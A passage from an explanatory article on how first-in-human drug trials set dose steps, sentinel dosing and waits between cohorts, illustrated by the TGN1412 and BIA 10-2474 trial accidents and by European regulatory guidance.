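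Penel and Kramar mention another safeguard, which caps each increase at double the current dose. If the current dose is 50 mg and the model would allow 180 mg, the next cohort gets 100 mg. If a toxicity at 100 mg then leads the model to allow only 130 mg, the next dose is at most 130 mg, which is already below the 200 mg cap. The cap protects patients mainly at the start, when the model has almost no human data.

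Investigators who use a model must still choose the cap and the step sizes by judgement. Goodman and colleagues limited trials to one level at a time but gave no guidance on how far apart the levels should be. Some newer designs also leave step sizes to judgement. Fortrea's *Going beyond classical oncology trial design* (2025) describes a shift from the 3+3 rule and the continual reassessment method towards designs such as the Bayesian optimal interval design. Fortrea runs trials for drug companies, so it has an interest in promoting newer methods. In a Bayesian optimal interval trial, investigators compare the observed toxicity rate with preset boundaries to decide whether to go up, stay or go down, but they still move between doses that they fixed beforehand.

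### What European regulators ask for

In section 7.4 of its 2017 guideline, the European Medicines Agency asks sponsors to state a maximum step ratio and a maximum number of cohorts in the protocol. The agency does not set a maximum ratio itself. For each dose level, sponsors should estimate the exposure, any likely adverse effects and, where feasible, the drug's intended effects.

The size of the steps should depend partly on how steeply toxicity or the drug's effects rise with dose, and on how uncertain the sponsor's estimate of that relationship is. A shallow dose-response curve in animals only weakly supports large steps if the animals respond differently from people.

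The agency also asks about non-linear pharmacokinetics, where exposure does not rise in proportion to the dose. If exposure may rise faster than the dose, the agency suggests smaller steps, particularly late in the trial. For example, if each doubling of the dose triples exposure and the sponsor wants exposure to no more than double at each step, the dose can rise by a factor of at most about 1.55. The agency also wants sponsors to consider that exposure can level off, perhaps because the gut cannot absorb any more of the drug, so that doubling the dose may hardly change exposure.

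Step size also depends on how reliably staff can detect an adverse effect before it becomes serious or irreversible. A falling blood count usually gives some warning, whereas a sudden disturbance of the heart rhythm may give none. When an effect may come without warning, smaller steps make sense even if the estimated risk is low.

Sponsors should revise the planned doses if results in people differ substantially from the predictions. They may need regulators to approve the change as an amendment, unless the protocol already contains criteria for making it. Amendments take time, so sponsors have a reason to write flexible rules in advance.

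### Steps in healthy-volunteer trials

Trials in healthy volunteers usually stop well short of the maximum tolerated dose, and their sponsors often choose doses to cover the range they expect to use in patients. *Safety of healthy subjects in first-in-human multiple-dose studies* pools 12 trials of repeated dosing by the drug company Bayer. Daily doses rose by a factor of at most 2.5 per step, and the highest daily dose in a trial was only 3 to 10 times the lowest. At some steps, the investigators kept the daily dose the same but split it in two. Volunteers tolerated the top dose poorly in one trial, which tested a drug that widens blood vessels. The figures come from a single company, and earlier human or animal results informed the doses, so they are weak evidence of how other sponsors raise single doses.

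Single-dose trials often double the dose at first and then take proportionally smaller steps. In *Two randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, dose-escalation phase 1 studies evaluating BTH1677*, volunteers received infusions of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 6 mg per kilogram of body weight. The antimalarial trial in *Single Ascending Dose Safety and Pharmacokinetics of CDRI-97/78* went from 80 mg to 160 and 320 mg, and then to 400, 500, 600 and 700 mg, so the ratio between successive doses fell from 2 to 1.17.

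Convenience influenced some of these doses. The antimalarial investigators calculated a starting dose of 96 mg from tests in rats but used 80 mg because that was the available formulation below it. After 400 mg, they added 100 mg each time. The last step in the APC148 trial, by contrast, was small because one participant had high exposure to the drug.

### Why steps shrink

Rubinstein and Simon explain that the early steps are large because investigators expect the first few doses to be far enough below the maximum tolerated dose for a big increase to be safe. This fits a common rule in cancer trials, which sets the starting dose at one tenth of the dose that kills 10% of mice. The full mouse dose, adjusted for body surface area, roughly predicts the maximum tolerated dose in people.

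If the prediction is right, the investigators need to raise the dose tenfold. Simon and colleagues' series reaches 9.3 times the starting dose in five steps and 12.4 times in six. The 33% steps begin at 7 times the starting dose, or 70% of the predicted maximum, which is a sensible place to slow down.

But predictions from mice are often wrong, and the steps shrink according to how many the investigators have taken, regardless of how close the dose is to causing harm. If the true maximum is 100 times the starting dose, the investigators slow to 33% steps when they have reached only 7% of it, and they need ten more steps to pass it. If the true maximum is just above twice the starting dose, the 67% increase that follows the first doubling takes them well past it.

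A schedule based on risk would look quite different. Suppose that the starting dose harms one person in a thousand, that the steepness *h* is 3, and that investigators will let the risk rise by at most 10 percentage points at each step. They could multiply the dose by up to 4.8 at the first step, but by no more than 1.31 and 1.20 at the next two. Here the steps shrink because of the shape of the curve, but investigators cannot calculate them for a new drug without knowing its starting risk and steepness.

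There is therefore a good reason for steps to shrink, but the percentages in the modified Fibonacci series are a convention. Rubinstein and Simon explain that Simon and colleagues used constant 40% steps for comparison because they saw no real justification for the Fibonacci approach. Two 40% steps nearly double the dose, which made them easy to combine with doublings. In two of Simon and colleagues' accelerated designs, investigators double the dose until one patient has a dose-limiting toxicity or two have moderate side effects, and then switch to 40% steps.

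Simon and colleagues also give a pharmacological reason not to make steps much smaller than this. Patients clear drugs at different rates, and the same patient may tolerate a dose better on one day than on another, so they doubt that a trial can usually locate the dose with a desired effect to within less than 40%. A smaller step may still be worth taking for safety. If *h* is 6, a 40% increase in dose raises a 5% risk to 28%, while a 20% increase raises it to 14%.

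## Spacing participants within a cohort

Small dose steps lower the risk to each participant, but they do not limit how many people take the same dose on the same morning. If that dose is harmful, the number of people hurt depends on how many have taken it before the first one falls ill. Investigators can limit this number with staggered dosing, leaving a set interval between successive participants or small groups. They can also use sentinel dosing, treating one or two people ahead of the rest, as the APC148 investigators did. European regulators first recommended this in 2007, a year after a London trial that put six healthy men in intensive care.

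### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 was an antibody meant to calm the immune system by activating certain T cells, a type of white blood cell. It had caused no detectable toxic or inflammatory effects in animals. The German company TeGenero sponsored the first trial in people, and the contract research company Parexel ran it in a unit at Northwick Park Hospital.

Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that staff gave eight men one infusion each, ten minutes apart, starting at 8 a.m. on 13 March 2006. Six received 0.1 mg of the antibody per kilogram of body weight, and two received saline. Each infusion lasted three to six minutes.

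Symptoms began about an hour later. Five of the six men on the antibody developed a severe headache after a median of 60 minutes (range 50 to 90), and all six had back pain after a median of 77 minutes. Their blood pressure fell after about four hours. At 12 hours one man could not get enough oxygen and went to intensive care on a ventilator. Doctors moved the other five there at 16 hours because they feared the same rapid decline. The antibody had set off a cytokine storm, in which immune cells release large amounts of inflammatory proteins, and the men's lungs and kidneys were failing. All six survived and spent 4 to 21 days in intensive care.

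The ratio of the onset lag *L* to the interval *T* matters here as it does for dose steps. If *T* is the time between participants, the number of people exposed by the first sign is

1 + *L*/*T*, with *L*/*T* rounded down.

If a reaction takes 60 minutes to appear and doses are given 10 minutes apart, seven of the eight volunteers will have been dosed by the time the first one reacts. The timing in the real trial was about as bad. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the sixth man to receive the antibody was dosed at 9 a.m., an hour after the first. Even if the first man's headache had come after 50 minutes and staff had stopped at once, they could have spared only one person.

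A longer interval would have helped, but how much depends on which sign would have made the staff stop. The table shows how many of the eight volunteers would have had their infusion by the time each sign appeared in the first man, assuming that he was on the antibody:

| First sign that stops the trial | Every 10 minutes | Every 90 minutes | Every 5 hours | Every 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
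| Headache, after 1 hour | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Low blood pressure, after 4 hours | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Need for intensive care, after 12 hours | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

People on placebo also get headaches, so a headache alone might well not have stopped the trial. In that case, a 90-minute interval would have been too short.

The ten-minute interval between infusions does not seem to have been chosen for safety. The information sheet stated that staff would stagger the infusions "for practical reasons". The protocol required at least 14 days of observation before the next cohort, so the planners had considered delayed reactions, but only as a danger to that next cohort. TeGenero had also considered a cytokine storm and judged the risk low. Neither the British regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the interval.

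The Royal Statistical Society noted that in monkeys, two of the proteins TeGenero measured had peaked two hours after the first dose, and another had peaked only after 24 hours. This was a good reason to leave at least a few hours between the first two men. Blood tests could not have made up for the short interval, because the protocol required samples to go to an off-site laboratory, and doctors did not have the results while the men were deteriorating.

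### What the inquiries recommended

The British government asked a group of experts led by Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. In its interim report, the group recommended that in similar trials only one person should receive the first dose, and that investigators should leave enough time for reactions to develop before treating anyone else (Pharmafile, *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*). Its final report, in December 2006, also recommended an appropriate period between individual volunteers (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, 2025, *Sentinel Dosing*).

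The Royal Statistical Society's working party, which reported three months later, called for a "proper interval" between doses, long enough for problems to emerge before the next person receives the drug. It said sponsors should justify the interval in the protocol and treat people simultaneously only if they can argue that the risk is very low. The working party saw no compelling reason for simultaneous dosing apart from speed, cost, convenience and slightly tidier measurements of drug concentration.

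The working party suggested waiting at least until the drug reaches its peak concentration in the blood or its greatest effect. It thought that waiting until the concentration has fallen back to a low level might be safer early in a trial. Sponsors should also state how long the laboratory will take to return results. If staff draw blood four hours after the dose and the results take another day, an interval that relies on that test has to be at least 28 hours.

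Placebos complicate spacing because the first participant may not receive the drug. In the TGN1412 trial, one of the first four volunteers, chosen at random, received a saline placebo. If staff had waited a day after dosing the first man, there was a one in four chance that they would have learned nothing about the drug's effects.

The working party compared two ways of treating six people with the drug and six with placebo. Investigators could dose all 12 one at a time in random order, with a proper interval between doses, which takes 11 intervals. Or they could dose them in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo, which takes only five. At one day per interval, pairing saves six days, and every wait follows a dose of the drug. But pairing also makes the order easier to guess, because there are only 64 possible sequences for the six pairs, compared with 924 for the single group of 12.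 If one member of a pair falls ill, everyone can guess what the other received.

### The current European rule

The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on these risks in 2007. The draft asked for sequential dosing within every cohort in trials of high-risk drugs. Bird, Bailey and colleagues, who had all served on the Royal Statistical Society's working party, complain in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* (2017) that consultation weakened this provision. The final version said only that it would "usually be appropriate" to give the first dose to a single person, although sponsors still had to justify dosing the others simultaneously.

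The European Medicines Agency now expects sentinels in every cohort, in both the single-dose and multiple-dose parts of a trial (2017 guideline, section 8.2.6). If the trial includes a placebo, one person on the drug and one on placebo may start together. Investigators then wait, review all the available data on the sentinels, and treat the rest of the cohort only if no stopping rule applies. Sponsors can leave out the sentinels if they give a clear scientific reason and the risk is low enough.

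The agency says sentinels may be useful later in a trial in several situations, including when doses are on the steep part of the dose-response curve, when the drug is close to saturating its target, and when symptoms worry the investigators but do not meet a stopping rule. The section requires a wait after the sentinels but sets no spacing for the remaining participants, so investigators could in principle treat five more people within an hour.

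The guideline also doesn't specify the interval in hours. The interval depends on how the drug's concentration and effects change over time, and on how uncertain the sponsor is about them. A drug with a half-life of six hours falls to about 6% of its peak after a day, so a one-day wait covers almost all of the exposure. An antibody with a half-life of two weeks is still at about 95% of its peak after a day. Waiting for it to clear would take months, so investigators have to base the interval on an estimate of when its effects will appear.

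*The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline* (Breithaupt-Grögler, Hardman and colleagues, 2019) describes a meeting of regulators and trial specialists in Leuven in September 2018. The regulators wanted sentinels dosed at least 24 to 48 hours before the other participants, depending on the half-life. They differed on how strictly to require sentinels. The British regulator accepted trials without them if the sponsor gave a suitable justification, whereas its German counterpart regularly objected when they were missing.

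Repeated dosing caused the most confusion at the meeting. A sentinel who has taken one dose of a daily drug reveals little about what happens once the drug has built up. In online polls, 57% of respondents had used sentinels in the multiple-dose part of a trial. Only 19% thought sentinels necessary if earlier volunteers had taken the same doses singly, while 65% said it depended. If the repeated doses would exceed the single doses, 74% thought sentinels necessary. The polls had between 46 and 68 respondents, mostly from companies that run or sponsor trials, so the results describe industry habits and don't show what works.

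The US Food and Drug Administration has issued no general guidance on sentinels, according to Bonate and colleagues, though it reportedly asks for them in many first-in-human trials. Its guidance for early trials of cell and gene therapies does cover staggering, and advises sponsors to leave enough time between participants for both immediate and somewhat delayed reactions to appear. The European guideline formally excludes these therapies. Cell and gene therapies may remain active for months or for life, and doctors usually cannot remove them, so the intervals are often weeks rather than days. Even weeks are too short to detect some gene-therapy injuries, which can appear months or years after treatment.

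### Waits in real protocols

Investigators choose quite different intervals, even for similar products. The Mexican trial reported in *Interim safety and immunogenicity results from an NDV-based COVID-19 vaccine* had 18 sentinels among its 90 volunteers. Investigators vaccinated at most one sentinel a day for each combination of dose and route. A safety committee then reviewed the data on all 18 before anyone else received the vaccine.

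Esen, Fischer-Herr and colleagues (2024), in *First-in-Human Phase I Trial to Assess the Safety and Immunogenicity*, tested another COVID-19 vaccine in Germany in cohorts of 12 people. In each cohort, investigators vaccinated one person first, the sentinel, and waited 48 hours. They then vaccinated two people at least four hours apart, then four more, and waited another 48 hours. They vaccinated the last five at intervals of at least 30 minutes. Speeding up in this way is sensible, since each clean result makes a very high risk less likely. However, the sentinel stayed at the study centre for only about the first four hours and staff followed up by telephone, so they would have learned of a later reaction mainly from the sentinel's own account.

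The 48-hour interval suited the vaccine fairly well, though the investigators could not have known this in advance. Most of the expected side effects, such as a sore arm or fatigue, began within two days, and there were no serious reactions.

In *First-in-human study on the pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of single escalating doses*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a hepatitis B drug to one man and one woman in each cohort, then waited 72 hours before treating the other eight participants. Giving both sentinels the drug, rather than giving one a placebo, doubles the number of people who can reveal a problem, but also the number at risk if the dose is very dangerous. The drug's concentration peaked within about two and a half hours, and its average half-life was at most 11.5 hours. Almost all of the drug had therefore gone by the end of the wait, which covered at least six half-lives.

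Some investigators space the sentinels from each other as well as from the rest of the cohort. In *Photochemical Internalization Enhanced Vaccination Is Safe*, a trial of a light-activated vaccine, staff dosed two sentinels one at a time, observing each for at least 40 hours, before dosing the remaining four participants. In the HIV vaccine trial reported in *Vaccination with mRNA-encoded nanoparticles drives early maturation of HIV bnAb precursors*, three sentinels received their doses at least 72 hours apart. An independent committee reviewed eight days of safety data before opening the trial to the other participants.

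Investigators who plan repeated doses can let the sentinels finish the course before the rest of the cohort starts. *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of fosmanogepix IV to oral switch* includes a study of an antifungal drug in which a sentinel pair completed seven days of dosing before the other six participants in the cohort began. *Recombinant fragment of human surfactant protein D* describes a stricter protocol for a trial of a lung treatment in premature babies. At every dose level, each of the first three babies must receive all three doses and complete 72 hours of observation before investigators recruit the next.

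These two designs deal directly with drugs that build up in the body. Starting pairs a day apart gives much less protection against a reaction that takes four days of dosing to appear. By the time the first person falls ill on day five, five pairs have started. The people on the drug have taken between one and five doses, so those who started later have at least had less exposure.

### What a sentinel can detect

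Suppose that a dose causes a serious reaction in a proportion *p* of people. If *n* people take it, the chance that at least one of them has the reaction is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an adverse effect occurs in 10% of treated people, investigators have a 10% chance of seeing it in a single treated sentinel. The chance of seeing at least one case rises to 47% with six treated people and reaches 95% with 29. A sentinel on placebo doesn't add to this chance, so a pair with one person on the drug and one on placebo is no more likely to reveal the effect than one treated person alone.

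The chance of detecting a reaction is lower when some cases appear after the wait ends. If a reaction affects 10% of people but only half of cases appear within 24 hours, observing one sentinel for a day has a 5% chance of detecting it. Observing six people for a day has a 26% chance, compared with 47% if all cases appeared within that time.

Spacing does not improve detection if everyone ends up taking the drug. Six people have the same 47% chance of revealing a 10% risk whether they take it in the same hour or over six weeks. What spacing can change is how many of them are hurt. The next table gives the average number harmed in a cohort of six treated people if investigators stop at the first serious reaction and every reaction appears within the wait:

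| Risk to each person | All six together | One sentinel, then five together | Three sentinels in turn, then three together | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3 | 1.75 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

In a cohort of six, a single sentinel prevents harm only by having a reaction, which happens with probability *p*. This spares the other five, of whom 5*p* would have had a reaction on average. A sentinel therefore prevents an average of 5*p*² reactions per cohort, which falls quickly as the risk falls, from five per cohort at a risk of 100% to one per 20 cohorts at 10%.

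Sentinels limit the damage from a very dangerous dose, but they often miss harms that a dose causes only occasionally. Much of the argument over whether to require sentinels comes from judging them by how well they detect these occasional harms.

### The case against routine sentinels

Bonate and colleagues, who wrote for the public policy committee of the American College of Clinical Pharmacology, want sponsors to use sentinels only when the drug warrants them. They argue that a sentinel adds delay and cost for little benefit when the new drug is closely related to an approved one. For example, the body may convert the new drug into an approved drug, or the new drug may be just one of the two mirror-image forms that an approved drug contains.

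Bonate and colleagues also use the detection formula to argue that a sentinel who stays well may give investigators a false sense of security. Serious reactions are rare in these trials. At a research unit owned by Pfizer, 11,028 healthy people received a study drug, and 11 had a serious adverse event related to it, or about 0.1%. One sentinel has almost no chance of revealing a risk that small. They would rather sponsors put more effort into choosing doses and studying the drug before the trial.

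They would still require sentinels for a long list of drugs, including those with a new mechanism, a steep dose-response curve, irreversible binding to the target, or toxic effects in animals that doctors could not monitor in people. They agree that TGN1412 would have qualified, and that a sentinel would have spared the other men. (They describe its symptoms as starting almost immediately, which makes the ten-minute interval look better than it was.)

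The point about false security is fair, but the low average rate of harm is weaker evidence against sentinels than it seems. If 1,000 drugs are each given to a first cohort of six people, and every drug has a 0.1% risk of a serious reaction, about six people will be harmed and sentinels will prevent almost none of this. If instead one of the drugs harms everyone who takes it and the rest are harmless, six people will again be harmed, but a sentinel will spare five of them. The average rate is the same in both cases, but sentinels are meant for the second, of which TGN1412 is an example.

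Section 8.2.6 of the European guideline lets sponsors make a case for leaving out sentinels, although Bonate and colleagues say it gives them no choice. European regulators want a reason for omitting a sentinel, while Bonate and colleagues want a reason for including one. The European default seems easier to defend, because wrongly omitting a sentinel could injure five more people, and the developer of a close relative of an approved drug should find it easy to explain why the risk is low.

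### The case for several sentinels

Bird and colleagues think that one sentinel pair is often too few. They were responding to the French trial of BIA 10-2474, in which investigators dosed a single pair 24 hours before the rest of the cohort, and only at the lowest dose. If people vary widely in susceptibility, one person's good result is weak evidence that the next person will be safe. Bird and colleagues therefore suggest that some or all cohorts may need several pairs, with at least 24 hours between pairs. They want regulators to check the justification separately for each cohort, which makes sense because the lowest dose is usually the least likely to cause harm.

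The extra pairs help most when the risk is high but not overwhelming. At a risk of 50%, going from one treated sentinel to three cuts the average number harmed from 1.75 to 1.06, and treating all six one at a time lowers it only to 0.98. Three sentinels therefore provide most of the benefit with three waits instead of the five that full sequencing needs. At a risk of 100%, the first sentinel is always harmed and dosing stops, so extra pairs add no protection. At 10%, even full sequencing prevents only about one injury for every eight cohorts, compared with treating all six at once.

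There is little direct evidence to settle the dispute. No published study seems to have counted how often a sentinel's reaction led investigators to stop a trial, lower the dose or treat the rest of the cohort more slowly. Such a count would need records from many trials, including those that companies abandoned early and never published. In 2007 the Royal Statistical Society asked regulators to set up a system for companies to share data on serious reactions in first-in-human trials. It also asked for the British regulator to report each year on these trials' designs and serious events, which would have been a good start.

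## Waiting between cohorts

The wait between cohorts determines how much investigators know when they choose the next dose, while spacing people out within a cohort limits how many of them one dose can hurt. Before escalating, investigators want to know whether anyone has fallen ill, how much of the drug reached the blood, and what it did to its target. These results take different amounts of time to get, so the wait depends on the slowest one that investigators require.

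### How long the data take

Staff usually notice symptoms first, because they are watching for them. Blood levels take longer, because staff must keep drawing blood until most of the drug has gone, and a laboratory must then measure the drug in every sample to calculate each person's exposure. The drug's effect can take longest to measure, because it may continue after the drug has gone.

All three delays mattered in the trial of BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France, in which a volunteer died in January 2016. The Portuguese company Bial was developing the drug, mainly for pain, and the contract research company Biotrial ran the trial. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis.

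Under Bial's protocol, *A double-blind, randomised, placebo-controlled, combined single and multiple ascending dose study* (2015), volunteers in the repeated-dose part would take the drug once a day for ten days. Staff would draw the last blood sample 72 hours after the final dose, on day 13, and see the volunteers again 14 to 21 days after they went home. The drug's half-life was about 10 hours or less, but anandamide levels were still raised 72 hours after the larger single doses.

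If investigators want complete blood results before going up, the shortest time from the start of one cohort to the start of the next is

dosing period + sampling after the last dose + laboratory and analysis time + review time.

Suppose the laboratory and the analysts need two weeks. With this protocol, the results arrive on day 27, and the next cohort can start on day 28 at the earliest. A laboratory that needed only three days would save 11 days per cohort without reducing safety. A sponsor can also save time by raising the dose without the latest results, as Bial did.

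### The rule in section 8.2.7

Under section 8.2.7 of its 2017 guideline, the European Medicines Agency expects investigators to treat everyone in one cohort and review their safety, blood-level and effect data "as appropriate" before starting the next cohort. It will sometimes accept fewer blood-level data or no data on the drug's effect at that point, but it makes no such exception for safety data.

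Reviewers should also look again at all the earlier cohorts. In the agency's example, the decision is based on 48-hour data and a significant event occurs on day seven. That may be too late to protect the second cohort, but reviewers can still consider the event before they approve the third. This review limits the damage to one extra cohort only if the harm appears before the third cohort starts. If it appears later, more cohorts will have received higher doses.

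The agency does not set a minimum number of days between cohorts. Sponsors choose the timing and state it in the protocol, which may allow a longer review if the data raise questions. Shortening a review always requires a substantial amendment. The stricter rule for shortening is sensible because the commercial pressure is nearly always to go faster.

Section 8.2.8 adds that the protocol should define how many participants must have completed their planned visits before a review. Reviewers should also consider anyone who dropped out after at least one dose. Otherwise, they could miss a volunteer who left because of a side effect. For drugs that block an enzyme, the agency suggests monitoring people until the enzyme has fully or nearly recovered.

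### The dose sequence in Rennes

The single-dose part ran from July to October 2015. Successive cohorts received 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 mg, with six people on the drug and two on placebo in each. The repeated-dose part began on 6 October, with cohorts of the same size taking 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and then 50 mg a day. The protocol did not set any of the repeated doses in advance, and Bird and colleagues point out that 50 mg appeared nowhere in it.

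They also report that most cohorts were only 7 to 14 days apart. The exceptions were gaps of 31 days before the second single-dose cohort and 18 days before the 50 mg cohort. The cohorts followed each other faster than the laboratory could return blood results. For single doses, the protocol allowed these results to arrive "with a lag time of 1 dose", so the second cohort's results had to be in before the fourth cohort started. For repeated doses, it required a review of only the "available" results.

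The French medicines regulator, ANSM, had authorised the trial, and after the accident it asked a committee of outside experts to explain what had happened. According to ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016), the investigators relied on blood levels from two cohorts earlier for every repeated dose from 10 mg upwards:

| Daily dose | Ratio to the previous dose | Latest repeated dose with blood results | Ratio to that dose |
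|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 2 | 2.5 mg | 4 |
| 20 mg | 2 | 5 mg | 4 |
| 50 mg | 2.5 | 10 mg | 5 |
| 100 mg (planned) | 2 | 20 mg | 5 |

The step to 50 mg was the largest in the repeated-dose part, and the investigators had to predict blood levels from a dose one-fifth as large. They had results from single doses of up to 100 mg, but single doses show little about what happens when a drug builds up.

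The drug's effect received even less attention. The committee calculated from animal studies that fully blocking FAAH in people would take 10 to 40 mg, but about 5 mg was enough in the volunteers. Bial had planned a separate study of the drug's effects, but only as the last part of the trial. Bird and colleagues found no dated record of which results the trial's safety committee had seen before it approved 50 mg.

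### The fifth and sixth doses

The 50 mg cohort started on 6 January 2016 without a sentinel. On 10 January, after his fifth dose, one man developed symptoms including blurred vision, a severe headache and slurred speech. He went to hospital that evening. At about eight the next morning, staff gave the rest of the cohort their sixth dose without waiting for the results of his brain scan. By late morning he was in a coma. Biotrial and Bial then suspended dosing, and he died on 17 January.

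Four of the other five people on the drug also developed neurological symptoms. According to Bird and colleagues, one of them already had symptoms on the fifth day, before the sixth dose.

The ANSM committee concluded that Biotrial did not at first consider the drug a possible cause. However, Bird and colleagues cite a French press report describing a letter in which Biotrial's duty doctor, when referring the man to hospital, asked whether the drug might be responsible.

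The protocol's stopping rules were of little use here. They advised against a higher dose if at least four people in a cohort had severe drug-related reactions of the same kind. For abnormal laboratory results, vital signs or heart tracings, the threshold was six people, which was everyone in the cohort taking the drug. Today's European minimum of one serious reaction is far stricter, but it applies only if someone judges the drug a possible cause. A safer rule would be to pause dosing for the whole cohort whenever a participant goes to hospital with an unexplained illness, and resume only once doctors have ruled out the drug as the cause.

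It is unclear how much harm the sixth dose did. The man who died had taken five doses, while one person who took six never developed symptoms.

### Why a single 100 mg dose had passed

The committee argued that the total dose explained why volunteers fell ill on 50 mg a day when six people had taken 100 mg at once without serious effects. The volunteers on 20 mg a day had taken 200 mg over ten days. Those on 50 mg a day reached the same total with their fourth dose and exceeded it with their fifth, on the day the first man fell ill.

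The committee thought the drug had probably built up in the brain. It reported that exposure had begun to rise faster than the dose, most likely because the body was clearing the drug as fast as it could. In some volunteers on 50 mg, the amount left in the blood before each dose was still rising slowly on the fifth and sixth days. The committee took this as a sign that the half-life had become longer than the roughly 10 hours measured after a single 100 mg dose.

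Rocha, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of FAAH Inhibitor BIA 10-2474*, dispute this. All of them had worked for Bial or taken consulting fees from it, and legal proceedings were still pending, but they published the averages for each cohort, which the committee had not done. The table shows exposure over 24 hours for each milligram of the daily dose, calculated from their figures:

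| Daily dose | Day 1 (ng·h/mL per mg) | Day 10 (ng·h/mL per mg) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | 159 | 210 | 1.32-fold |
| 5 mg | 142 | 182 | 1.28-fold |
| 10 mg | 139 | 220 | 1.58-fold |
| 20 mg | 149 | 233 | 1.56-fold |
| 50 mg | 155 | not reached | – |

The day 1 figures are nearly flat, whereas they would have risen with the dose if the body had been struggling to clear the larger doses. Single-dose results were similar between 40 and 100 mg, the range in which the committee thought the trouble began. Exposure per milligram rose by only 5% over that range, though it rose by about 70% between 2.5 and 100 mg.

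The committee has a slightly better case on the half-life. At 20 mg a day, the average half-life was 7.7 hours on day 1 and 10.2 hours on day 10, although staff also sampled for longer after the last dose, which may account for some of the difference. In the simplest model, repeated dosing raises exposure by a factor of

1 / (1 − 2^(−*T*/*t*)),

where *T* is the time between doses and *t* is the half-life. With doses 24 hours apart and a half-life of 10.2 hours, this comes to 1.24, compared with the 1.56 that the investigators measured. The drug therefore built up somewhat more than its half-life suggests.

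This is still much too little to explain the accident through blood levels alone. If exposure at 50 mg a day had also risen 1.56-fold, it would have reached only about half the exposure from the single 100 mg dose. Rocha and colleagues put it at two-thirds, which does not seem to match their figures. Blood levels cannot rule out a build-up in the brain, but Rocha and colleagues see little evidence of one in people or animals.

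Damage can also build up even when the drug itself does not. Suppose each 50 mg dose permanently disables 30% of the remaining supply of a brain protein, and the body cannot replace any within ten days. A single 100 mg dose, equivalent to two 50 mg doses, would disable 51%. Ten daily doses of 20 mg would disable 76%, and five daily doses of 50 mg would disable 83%. If people fall ill after losing 80%, only the 50 mg cohort falls ill, starting on the fifth day.

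These numbers are chosen to fit the case, and nobody has identified such a protein. But the general idea is plausible, because BIA 10-2474 blocked its intended target, FAAH, in much the same way. Rocha and colleagues reported that single doses above 2.5 mg kept FAAH more than 90% blocked for at least three days, long after most of the drug had left the blood.

Blocking FAAH is unlikely to have caused the harm, since other drugs have blocked it without similar harm. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that, after nearly 18 months of investigation, the American and European regulators attributed the harm to BIA 10-2474 acting on something other than FAAH. One possible explanation comes from a laboratory study, covered in BioCentury's *Team describes off-target effects of Bial's FAAH inhibitor* (2017), in which the drug blocked several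 fat-splitting enzymes that another FAAH inhibitor did not. Rocha and colleagues doubt that the unintended targets found so far were responsible and call the harm "fundamentally unexplained".

### What could have helped

Three of the French committee's six recommendations concern how investigators raise the dose. The committee wanted them to avoid multiplying the dose by a constant factor, especially by two or more, or at least to reduce the factor towards the end. It also wanted them to consider blood results from the dose immediately below, looking at the most extreme individuals as well as the average. And it suggested staggering participants in repeated-dose cohorts, as investigators already did with single doses.

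Waiting longer before the 50 mg cohort would probably have helped least. The gap was already 18 days. That was too short to get the 20 mg blood results, but they would have been reassuring, because exposure on day 10 was 2.1 times that at 10 mg, almost exactly in line with the dose. There was also little delayed harm to find. When doctors later re-examined all 84 people who had taken the drug in earlier cohorts, they found no neurological symptoms. Brain scans showed one abnormality, a lesion of unknown date in the cerebellum. Bird and colleagues cite a press report that this volunteer had been in the 10 mg repeated-dose cohort and had twice had blurred vision. An early scan might have raised the alarm, but someone would have had to take the blurred vision seriously enough to order it.

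The committee thought the jump from 20 to 50 mg had probably contributed significantly to the accident. Rocha and colleagues reply that the investigators had gone from 40 to 100 mg in the single-dose part without trouble, which is weak reassurance if the harm came from repeated dosing. None of the six people on 20 mg a day became seriously ill, while five of the six on 50 mg did, so a smaller step to a dose in between might well have harmed fewer people.

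But if the total dose is what matters, a smaller step mostly delays the harm. Volunteers on 40 mg a day would have passed 250 mg, the total at which the first man fell ill, on day seven, and those on 30 mg would have passed it on day nine. The body might have repaired more of the damage at this slower pace, but nobody knows whether it could.

Staggering doses within the cohort would probably have helped most, provided that the interval was long enough. Rocha and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that a 24-hour delay would have achieved nothing, because the first symptoms came five to seven days after the first dose. If the man who fell ill first had started a day before the others, and staff had stopped dosing as soon as he went to hospital, the others would have taken four doses instead of six. Their total would have been 200 mg, which the 20 mg cohort had tolerated.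 But a sentinel whose symptoms began on day seven would have given the others no useful warning.

A sentinel who finished all ten days before anyone else started would have been much better. Five of the six people on the drug became ill, so a sentinel chosen at random would have had a five in six chance of becoming ill, and the other five would then have been spared. On average, about 1.7 people would have been harmed instead of five. Waiting would add at least ten days per cohort, a delay investigators could reasonably accept only at the higher doses.

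The investigators could also have avoided the accident by paying attention to the drug's effect. Raising a single dose from 5 to 100 mg increased exposure to anandamide only 1.7-fold, so the higher doses added risk for little extra effect. The committee wanted investigators to adjust doses to the drug's effect as well as its blood levels, and the European Medicines Agency now tells sponsors to consider the point at which a drug fully blocks its target when they set the maximum exposure. Rocha and colleagues object that investigators had safely tested another FAAH inhibitor at 133 times the dose needed for a full block. That is evidence about the other drug's safety, not a reason to give healthy volunteers ten times as much BIA 10-2474 as it took to block the enzyme.

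## Harm that appears after the observation window

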